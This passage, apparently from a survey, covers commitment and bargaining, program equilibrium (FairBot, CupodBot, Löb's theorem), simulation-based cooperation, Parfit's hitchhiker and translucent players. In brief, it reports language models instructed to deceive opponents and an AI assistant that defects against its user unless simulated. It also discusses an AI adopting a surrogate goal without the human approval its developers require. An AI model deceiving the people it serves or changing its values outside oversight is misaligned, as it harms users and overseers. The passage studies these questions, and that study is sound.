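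An agent could also make greedy demands unprofitable without always refusing them. In the number-writing game, it could write 5 if it foresees a 5. If it foresees a 9, it could write 1 with probability 0.55 and 5 otherwise. The other player then gets $4.95 on average by writing 9, which is less than the $5 she would get by writing 5. Against someone who writes 9 anyway, the agent gets 55 cents on average, where an agent that always writes 5 gets nothing. If the other player recognises the policy with probability c and writes 5, it earns

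5c + 0.55(1 − c) dollars,

which is more than the $1 it could get by always giving way if c is above about 10%. An agent that always writes 5 needs 20%.

In the discussion of DiGiovanni's agenda, a commenter suggested that clever agents would solve the problem with a policy of this kind, since nobody gains by threatening an agent known to follow it. The reply was that the other side may have committed earlier, when it expected the agent to follow some other policy. For the policy to work, the other side also has to accept that $5 is the fair amount. Soto suggests that it might instead punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own.

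### Leaving room for revision

Agents could also commit less firmly. Open-minded updatelessness lets some of an agent's early beliefs change, which protects it from some of its early mistakes. But an opponent who can foresee what will make the agent back down may create those conditions. Soto therefore thinks the theory only helps to find partial commitments that look safe given what we know now, and doesn't remove the trade-off. A defender of the approach answered that an agent that knows of a specific danger in revising can take it into account and decide not to revise.

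Alternatively, everyone could agree to a waiting period. Each side announces its commitment, but nothing is binding until the period ends. Each then confirms or withdraws, depending on what the others have decided. Two players who had both announced 9 would see the problem while they could still withdraw. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so they could start a new race to confirm first. They would also need a way to detect a player who had secretly made a binding commitment before the period began.

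### Agreeing how to fall back

DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflicts between AI systems. His research agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose an agent fears that a blackmailer will threaten to burn down its house. It could make itself give in just as readily to threats against a worthless vase. A blackmailer who finds it easier to smash a vase than to burn down a house will then threaten the vase. He can demand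 as much as before, but if the agent refuses, carrying out the threat does little harm. He will keep threatening the house unless he believes the agent will respond to both threats in the same way.

Two agents can also add a fallback to their original plans. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if this leads to conflict, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they accept it if the proposals match. DiGiovanni describes a version in which neither side ends up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand. In the number-writing game, two players who both wrote 9 would then get $1 each instead of nothing.

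But a fallback makes high demands safer. If a player who demands $9 never does worse than she would by giving in, she has no reason to demand less, and two players who might have settled on $5 each could end up with $1 each. The other player will therefore agree to a fallback only if he can tell that her demand is no higher than it would have been without one. To do that, he has to recognise what she would have done in a situation that never arises, which may be harder than checking what she has promised to do.

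*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agents that are less able to verify commitments, including agents that can check a commitment only after the other side has acted. It gives efficient methods for finding out whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some cases, but other cases are NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the games get larger.

Even a good fallback is useless to an agent that has already ruled it out. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This rule is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AI systems had left nobody alive to approve the change.

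## When can programs verify each other's commitments?

A commitment that depends on another's commitment is useful only if each side can check what the other has committed to. This should be easiest when both sides are programs that can read each other's code before they act. However, reading a program's code doesn't always reveal what it will return. If each program waits to find out what the other will do, both may wait forever.

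### Program equilibrium

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Two players who choose their actions directly will both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other program's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Some programs never stop running, so the rules need a default action for them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests defection. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined the term in 2004. A program equilibrium is a Nash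 equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, but the actions the programs return don't have to be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work from 1984. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program also doesn't have to work out what its opponent will do, because an exact copy will do whatever it does.

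This equilibrium is fragile because the test compares the programs' texts rather than their policies, which are what matter to the players. If one player adds a comment to the code, the two texts differ and both programs defect, even though the comment has no effect when the program runs. The same happens if two people write the same idea in different programming languages.

FairBot tries to recognise another program's policy by searching for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can get more than 2 by playing against it. Therefore, if two FairBots cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

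The two programs cooperate, although both proof searches appear certain to reach their limit and fail. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, and the opponent cooperates only after proving the same about FairBot, so each proof seems to depend on the other being found first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the programs would cooperate, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

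### Löb's theorem

Two FairBots do cooperate if their limit is high enough. It is easiest to see why without the limit. Write □p for the statement that p has a proof in some fixed system, such as PA. Löb's theorem, which also explained the self-fulfilling spurious proofs, then says:

If the system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

The condition is hard to meet for most statements, because a system can't generally prove that whatever it proves is true. FairBot meets it by design. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates with itself exactly when it finds a proof of p, so anyone who reads the code can prove □p → p. By Löb's theorem there is a proof of p, which both programs find, so they cooperate.

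The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if ψ is provable, then p", so that the system proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). The proof then proceeds within the system as follows.

1. Suppose that ψ is provable. Then □ψ → p is provable too, since it is equivalent to ψ.
2. If ψ is provable, the system can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. Together with line 1, this gives a proof of p. So □ψ → □p.
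3. FairBot's code guarantees that □p → p. So □ψ → p.
4. Line 3 is the sentence ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. Because it has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ. By line 3, it proves p.

Neither FairBot has to go first, because the proof doesn't trace the searches step by step. It uses only the fact that each FairBot cooperates if its search succeeds.

The programs can also cooperate if their source code differs, for example in a comment or in the programming language. Suppose that A cooperates if it proves that B does, and B cooperates if it proves that A does. Let p now be "A and B both cooperate". A proof of p gives each program the proof it is looking for, so □p → p holds again and both cooperate.

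Demski offers a less mysterious way to see this for idealised programs that can tell whether any statement has a proof of any length, like those in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (LaVictoire and others, 2014). One can calculate what such programs do by imagining a series of rounds, in which "provable" means "true in every earlier round". Round 0 has no earlier rounds, so everything counts as provable and both FairBots cooperate. Both therefore cooperate again in round 1, and in every round after that. In these imagined rounds, FairBot follows a strategy for repeated games called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

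### How long does the search have to be?

A real FairBot can only search for proofs up to some length, say k characters. If the shortest proof of cooperation is longer than that, both searches fail and both programs defect. The proof has to mention k, which takes about log k characters. It also contains statements about the existence of other proofs, which add to its length. Let E(n) be the number of characters needed to prove that some n-character proof exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a system designed to make proofs easy to check.

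His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable limit f(k) on proof length. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Suppose also that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k). Then the system proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. The system must be able to describe any computation, write k in about log k characters, and use abbreviations.

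For two FairBots with the same limit, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than the number of digits the proof needs to write k down. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, for instance, writing it down takes only 101 digits. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

Critch also covers programs with different designs and different limits. Each program searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's program and G is an allowance for reasoning about longer programs. He calls a program fair if the system can prove that the program cooperates whenever it finds such a proof of the opponent's cooperation. Any two fair programs cooperate once both of their k's are large enough, provided that G grows fast enough to satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) grows more slowly than k but still meets the earlier condition. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) can be (log₂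 k)² and G(ℓ) can be 7ℓ². An opponent whose program is 1,000 characters long then adds seven million characters to the limit, even if that opponent searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

### Programs that cooperate by default

CupodBot is a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other, by the same argument as before. Let p be "both defect". A proof of p would make both defect, so □p → p, and by Löb's theorem, p is provable.

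*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever their shared limit is.

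Demski's rounds give the same answers for programs with unlimited searches.

| Round | FairBot against FairBot | CupodBot against CupodBot | FairBot against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both cooperate | Both defect | FairBot cooperates, CupodBot defects |
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both defect | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| 2 and later | Both cooperate | Both defect | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

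CupodBot gets nothing here, although it can read all of FairBot's code and FairBot does defect. The problem is that FairBot defects because its search for a proof fails, and verifying that failure means ruling out every proof up to the limit. A successful search is easy to verify by showing the proof it found.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a program's action can't always be proved within the same limit. They describe a program that looks for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so in a sound system it finds none and defects. No proof that it will defect therefore fits within its limit.

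This makes it harder to improve FairBot, which cooperates with a program that always cooperates and so gets 2 when it could safely have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot should pass this test, since it does defect against that program. But it defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA can't prove this failure without assuming that PA is consistent. The original PrudentBot, which had no limit on its searches, therefore made this check in PA with an added axiom saying that PA is consistent. For programs with limited searches in a single system, Duclaux and colleagues connect such checks to the open problem of whether a system can prove, in about n characters, that it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n characters.

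### Running the other program

In practice, it may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about an opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program could run its opponent instead, but if each program runs the other, neither ever stops.

Oesterheld found a way round this in 2019. His version of FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, the first runs a copy of the second, which may run a copy of the first, and so on. Each new copy has a chance ε of stopping the chain by cooperating. That cooperation is then copied back up the chain, so both programs cooperate.

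If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 programs on average, including the first. It exceeds 100 programs with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and it ends with probability 1.

The leap of faith costs little. A program that always defects catches this version of FairBot cooperating 5% of the time, and earns

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10,

which is much less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. An opponent that cooperates with probability q faces cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and its average payoff works out as 1.1 + 0.9q. This is highest when q is 1. For other values of ε the payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, so cooperating is best whenever ε is below one half.

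With three players, each program has two others to simulate. At ε = 0.05, every simulation leads to 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent isn't always enough. Suppose player 1's program is meant to punish whoever defects. It simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected only because its own simulation showed player 3 defecting, and player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

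Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program first uses the list to set the depth of its simulations. It then runs the others with the beginning of the list removed, which guarantees that their simulations are shallower. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game, and each has access to the whole history that led to a defection.

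Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs is achievable in some program equilibrium if the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently and it gives each player at least what she could get if all the others tried to minimise her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this minimum is 1. His proof relied on comparing the programs' code, which is fragile. With shared random numbers, simulation can achieve almost all the payoffs possible in such games, including any that exceed each player's minimum, even if some require players to coordinate their random choices. Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

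Simulation gives the same result for two programs that act alike, so a comment in the code doesn't affect it. But simulation requires enough computing power to run the opponent, which the predictor in ASP lacks.

### FairBot and the two boxes

FairBot's rule seems to give the weaker predictor another way to succeed. Slepnev's correspondent proposed a predictor that fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. This predictor follows FairBot's rule, with "fill the box" in place of "cooperate".

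The correspondent thought that the predictor would only need a short proof that the agent one-boxes *when the box is full*, and was quite sure, correctly, that a Löbian argument would turn this into a proof that the agent one-boxes. Suppose that the proof system proves "if the box is full, the agent one-boxes". A proof that the agent one-boxes would make the predictor fill the box, and a full box would make the agent one-box. So if "the agent one-boxes" is provable, it is true, and the system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that the agent one-boxes, and a predictor with a high enough limit will find it and fill the box.

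An agent that copies the prediction therefore gets $1,000,000. When the boxes were transparent, the predictor could choose what such an agent got, because either prediction would have come true. Here the prediction depends on the predictor's search rule. A predictor with CupodBot's rule, which leaves the box empty only if it proves two-boxing, would by the same argument find a proof that a copying agent two-boxes. The agent would then get only $1,000, even though this rule sounds more generous. If the predictor searches for both kinds of proof, the result depends on details such as which one it finds first.

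Slepnev answered that a UDT agent would still two-box, because it compares the payoffs of both actions. The premise that the agent one-boxes when the box is full is therefore false, so a sound predictor will never prove it. Slepnev wrote that to get FairBot-style cooperation, the agent must also search only for one-sided proofs.

One such agent looks for a proof that the opaque box is full, one-boxes if it finds one, and otherwise two-boxes. If the agent and the predictor each make the right allowance for the length of the other's program, both are fair in Critch's sense, so the agent one-boxes and the box is full. Critch's theorem allows their proof-search limits to differ enormously, so the agent can search for far longer than the predictor and still get the million.

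This isn't the general theory that Slepnev wanted, though. The agent wins because its programmer left out the comparison that causes problems for UDT. It would leave the $1,000 behind even if the host filled the opaque box for everyone. It would also take only the opaque box if the other one held $2,000,000, because it doesn't take the payoffs into account. An agent modelled on PrudentBot could check that the predictor would have left the box empty for a two-boxer, but it would then have to prove that a search fails.

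Nesov thinks of the predictor as a contract, a simple process whose result the agent uses to guide its behaviour. To benefit, the agent must choose how to respond to the prediction without using what it knows about the prediction. Once it has chosen, it is in the same position as an agent facing transparent boxes. In his view, a large agent has reason to think like a small one when others need to follow its thinking.

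FairBot meets this requirement because its programmer fixes the response before the search begins. Policy selection is an attempt to get the same separation in an agent that chooses its own response.

### Language models that read strategies

Until recently, few programs could understand much of an opponent's code. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three entries in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's source code ignored that code and played at random. Language models can read ordinary code without a formal proof, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it.

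Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and strategy names, and 84.2% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that used random numbers.

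A predictor this accurate would easily be good enough for Newcomb's problem. If it were right 88% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxers would get $880,000 on average and two-boxers $121,000. But the test was easier than the predictor's task, because nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader, and because the opponent was a fixed program, so the models never had to predict a program that was also reading them.

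In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, each model saw its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some models to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. All three kinds did best against the models told not to deceive. The deceptive models took some advantage of those models but didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

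Reading code probably didn't produce this cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards simple rules that respond to the other player's past moves, which work in repeated games even when players can't read each other's code. When the researchers used the payoffs to simulate evolution, honest and deceptive populations were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain payoff-maximisers drove out both the honest and the deceptive programs.

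Glass used strategies written as short English documents instead of code. In his game, one player either splits a sum of 60 equally with another or keeps it all, and then they swap roles. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy implies. Nine strategies played each other and themselves, which made 81 decisions, 55 of them to share. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first. Unconditional sharing came eighth. Unconditional taking came last because only the unconditional sharer shared with it.

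Such a reader can recognise a policy written in different words, where a comparison of texts would fail and a proof search might find nothing, but it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy as a hostile one. Mirror also shares a difficulty with FairBot. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules, so the rules alone don't determine the outcome. Löb's theorem resolves this for FairBots. In Glass's game, the outcome depended on the language model's output, which was to share.

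Language models may also make formal proofs more practical. They wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues in about two months, and a proof checker verified every theorem. But humans designed the definitions and statements, and the programs under study were only a few lines long.

### Is this the program that will run?

All these results assume that the program a player reads is the one her opponent will run. Otherwise, a player could show her opponent a FairBot but run a program that defects. The opponent would correctly prove that the FairBot cooperates, cooperate in return, and get nothing.

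Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. Suppose that a player can always change what her program does without changing what her opponent's program observes. Her opponent will still act as before, so she can switch to defecting and gain 1. If both players can do this, a pair of programs can be an equilibrium only if its actions were already an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Even detailed knowledge of each other's programs doesn't help the players unless it would reveal a change in behaviour.

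They also varied transparency, meaning how much each of eight programs could find out about its opponent. More transparency generally increased both the maximum cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. The exceptions were narrow ranges where the programs knew little.

### Which agreement?

Perfect transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching to a program that cooperates with a defector. For the same eight programs with fully readable code, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperate, in another they always defect, and in the third they both cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used FairBot at least a ninth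 of the time.

In the simulations of evolution, every population ended in full cooperation when the library of programs was smaller, and 97.5% did when it held ten programs. These figures depend on which programs are available, and a population that adjusts over many generations has an advantage over two strangers who meet once.

The prisoner's dilemma has an obvious agreement to aim for, but in the number-writing game, Tennenholtz's theorem allows every division of the $10. For example, one player could submit a program that writes 9 against one particular program and 10 against any other. The other player could submit that particular program, which writes 1 against the first program and 10 against any other. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then write 10 and leave nothing. The same construction works for $5 each, or for $1 and $9.

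Each player wants their own program to be the one that writes 9, so they may race to submit first, as in the commitment races described earlier. Proofs don't remove this conflict. Suppose one program accepts a deal only if it can prove it will get at least $5, the other requires a proof that it will get at least $6, and both write 10 if their search fails. Each program can read the other's code, but no such proofs exist, so both write 10 and both players get nothing.

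## When can a predictor tell an honest policy from an imitation?

In program equilibrium, each player can read the program that will act for the other. Someone who accepts a promise usually has much less information. She has to act first, and a person who means to break the promise can use the same words as one who means to keep it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard example, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell with numbers. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert. She will take the agent to the city if it promises to go to a cash machine there and pay her $1,000. She can't enforce the promise once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Staying in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

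Once the agent reaches the city, it already knows that it is safe, so a CDT or EDT agent would keep the $1,000. If these agents know themselves well enough to foresee this, neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably detect the lie and drive on. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays, so it usually gets the ride.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The ride corresponds to the full box, and the fare to the $1,000 that the agent leaves behind. The agent learns what the driver predicted by arriving in the city, just as it learns the prediction in ASP by simulating the predictor. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life, and they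 put little trust in intuitions that change with the story.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a version of causal decision theory that evaluates policies and ignores certain later observations. Barnett admits that ignoring them is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances. The hitchhiker needs to ignore the observation that it has reached the city, because that observation tempts it to break its promise.

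### How good must the driver's judgement be?

Call an agent honest if it keeps its promise once the driver has trusted it. Let b be the value of the ride to the agent, and c the cost of keeping the promise. The driver trusts an honest agent with probability h, and she trusts a dishonest agent that makes the same promise with probability d. On average the honest agent gains h(b − c) and the dishonest one gains db. Honesty therefore does better when

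h(b − c) > db, that is, when d/h < 1 − c/b.

In the desert case, c/b is 0.001, so an honest agent gains more on average than a liar unless the driver trusts liars at least 99.9% as often as she trusts honest agents. If her 99% accuracy applies to both kinds, an honest agent gains 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, and a liar gains 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The more a promise costs to keep, the better the driver must be at telling honest agents from dishonest ones. If c/b is 0.1, she must trust dishonest agents less than 90% as often as honest ones. For example, if she trusts 80% of honest agents, she must trust fewer than 72% of dishonest ones. The last column of the table gives the accuracy she needs if she is equally good at recognising both kinds.

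| Cost of keeping the promise, as a share of the benefit | d/h must be below | Accuracy must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 50.03% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 90.9% |

Only the ratio of d to h matters. A driver who trusts 2% of honest agents and 1% of dishonest ones leaves nearly everyone in the desert, but the honest agents still do better if keeping the promise costs less than half of what the ride is worth. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, d equals h, and honest agents do worse even if keeping the promise costs a cent. An agent in Drescher's problem is in the same position if it resolves to one-box but can't convince the predictor that it will.

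The formula leaves out guilt, reputation and the effort of keeping up a deception, all of which favour honesty. It also compares whole policies, so it doesn't show whether a rational agent would still pay after reaching the city.

### Planting flowers

The driver can only question the agent, but someone who is about to run a program can inspect it first. Demski imagines an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, so it may have no interest in flowers. The creator examines the code carefully and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but the agent prefers it to never having existed. The question is whether the agent should plant the flowers.

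Here b is the value of existing and c is what the agent loses by planting. Once the agent knows that it is running, it knows that the creator trusted it, so planting looks like only a loss. But if the agent reasons this way and the creator reads its code correctly, the creator never runs it.

Policy selection solves this problem if the agent can choose its policy before it works out that it exists. Demski notes that this may not be possible. If the agent's axioms describe the agent itself, or if it starts out with sense data, it may be able to infer its own existence immediately. The hitchhiker has some time in the desert to think while the driver's decision is still open, but the flower-planting agent can think only after its creator has decided.

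The creator also has to understand the policy. If an agent would plant the flowers for reasons she can't follow, she can't predict that it will plant them, so she doesn't run it. Demski says that good policies should ideally have some structure that makes them legible, whereas his algorithm chooses blindly from a list of programs.

### What can a reader learn from the code?

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will plant flowers. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written, provided that some programs have it and others don't.

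The halting problem gives a short proof for this case. Take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q stops, plants flowers. The new program plants flowers if and only if Q stops. A procedure that could decide whether each such program plants flowers could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which no procedure can do.

However, the creator doesn't need to classify every program correctly. She can search for a proof that an agent will plant flowers, and refuse to run it if she doesn't find one. If her proof system is sound, no agent that would break its promise can pass, so d is zero. Any agent with some chance of passing then does better by being honest, as long as c is less than b. Because of Rice's theorem, she will still reject some honest agents whose code is too complicated for her to analyse.

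An agent that wants the creator to recognise its honesty should therefore be easy to analyse. For example, it could first plant the flowers, in a loop that repeats a fixed number of times, and then start its complicated thinking. If it has to think first, the planting could be controlled by a short routine that the rest of the program can't change. The creator then has to understand only the routine and whatever protects it.

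A deadline also avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, because a creator with enough computing power can run the program until then, as the limited predictor does.

A creator who has all of a program's code may still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose a program computes a digit of π too distant for her to compute, and plants flowers only if the digit is odd. She can't do better than a 50% estimate that it will plant them. If she runs only agents that she is nearly sure will plant flowers, she will reject this one even if the digit is odd. She can predict a program that computes the same digit but plants flowers regardless of the result, because she can skip the computation.

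In an early forum discussion of ASP, one reader observed that strategies based on simulating the predictor are opaque to it, while strategies based on high-level reasoning are transparent. The reader concluded that the result in ASP depends on how the agent computes its choice as well as what it chooses. The digit example suggests that simulating the predictor makes a policy opaque only if the agent's action depends on the simulation's result. Drescher's agent simulates the predictor but remains predictable, because it two-boxes whatever it finds. Even an agent that copies the prediction isn't always opaque, since a predictor with FairBot's rule can recognise it.

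### Translucent people

People can't read each other's source code, but they can partly judge each other's dispositions. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this fact in *Morals by Agreement*. He calls people translucent if others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, a person has reason to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because this disposition brings the best results she can practically get from dealing with them. Once she has it, acting on it is rational. Gauthier calls people with this disposition constrained maximisers, and people who always do what benefits them most at the time straightforward maximisers.

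*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) concludes that constrained maximisers do better when people are transparent, and in some cases when they are translucent. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows which cases these are. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her. If a share r of the population is constrained, the average payoffs are

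1 + rp − (1 − r)q for a constrained maximiser, and

1 + 2rq for a straightforward one.

The constrained maximiser does better when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is how often she recognises her own kind, q is how often she falls for an impostor, and r is the fraction of the population that is constrained. The ratio must be just over 2 if nearly everyone is constrained, above 3 if half are, and above 11 if only a tenth are.

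The hitchhiker has an easier problem, needing only to be recognisable. A constrained maximiser also has to recognise others, and each mistake lowers her payoff. When r is 1, there are no impostors to exploit her, and the requirement reduces to the earlier formula. A trusted defector gains 2 over mutual defection and a trusted cooperator gains 1, so c/b is one half and d/h must be below one half.

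Gauthier accepted that people who judge others badly won't benefit from constraint, but he argued that they are irrational for failing to learn to detect insincerity, not for constraining themselves. He also argued that a constrained maximiser should cooperate only in ways that would be nearly optimal and fair if everyone followed them, because someone who accepts anything better than universal non-cooperation will often lose. The agent that settles for $1 in the number-writing game is an example.

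Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) argues that translucency can't take just any values and that Gauthier's case for constraint is defective. That case may apply only to a single person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has a similar limitation, because it treats r as fixed. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose, and nobody has a reason to become the first constrained maximiser in a population without any.

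Parfit raised a more basic objection. He thought it would be best for us to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to break our promises whenever doing so benefited us. Parfit (2001) accepts for the sake of argument that we are too translucent for this to work. But then it might also be in our interests to become people who carry out their threats and ignore the threats of others. If it is rational to act on a disposition because it was advantageous to acquire, then it is rational to carry out a disastrous threat as well as to pay the driver. A predictor who can recognise an honest policy can also recognise a bully's, so making agents easier to read doesn't by itself make them behave better.

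### When intentions can leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) develops a general theory of games in which a player's decision may leak to the others. In its first example, two firms each decide whether to cooperate or to sue the other. A firm gains a small reward r if it sues and loses a larger amount p if it is sued. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate, but thinks a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and lead the other to sue too. Suing would gain it r − pε on average, so it cooperates if pε is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $50 million, the firm would break even at a 2% chance of a leak.

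In ordinary game theory, a player compares her strategies while holding fixed her beliefs about what others will do. Halpern and Pass let those beliefs change with the strategy she is considering. A player is rational in their sense if she couldn't expect to do better by switching, given how she thinks the others would respond.

They then ask what players can do if everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would remain rational even if she switched strategies, and so on. If switching never affects anyone else, the answer is the same as in ordinary game theory. If it can affect them in any way, the theory rules out a strategy only when some other strategy's worst payoff is better than its best payoff. One then removes such strategies and repeats the test on the remaining game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 2 and the worst payoff from defecting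 is 1, so cooperation survives. One-boxing survives in Newcomb's problem by the same test, since its best result is $1,000,000 and the worst result of two-boxing is $1,000. Two-boxing also survives, so the theory permits either, and the choice depends on what the player believes about the predictor.

*Translucent Players* (2016) makes these beliefs more specific by supposing that the other player would detect a switch with probability α and respond to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects cooperation gets 2 by cooperating. If detection would lead the other player to defect, her expected payoff from defecting is 3(1 − α) + α = 3 − 2α, so she should cooperate if α is above one half.

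### Paying to simulate the other player

Analysing a program takes work, unlike picking up information from leaks or facial expressions. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of her payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. They note that Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker resemble such games, except that the predictor in those problems usually follows a fixed rule. In simulation games, the predictor has her own interests and may decide that simulating the other player isn't worth it.

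In their main example, Alice has savings of $100,000, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble gets all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect and turns down the offer. Bobble then shares some of the source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in isolation and learn what it will do. They assume that the assistant can't react to being in a simulation.

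In equilibrium, Alice can't simulate Bobble every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, so she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, which would give Bobble a reason to defect. In the equilibrium that helps them both, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

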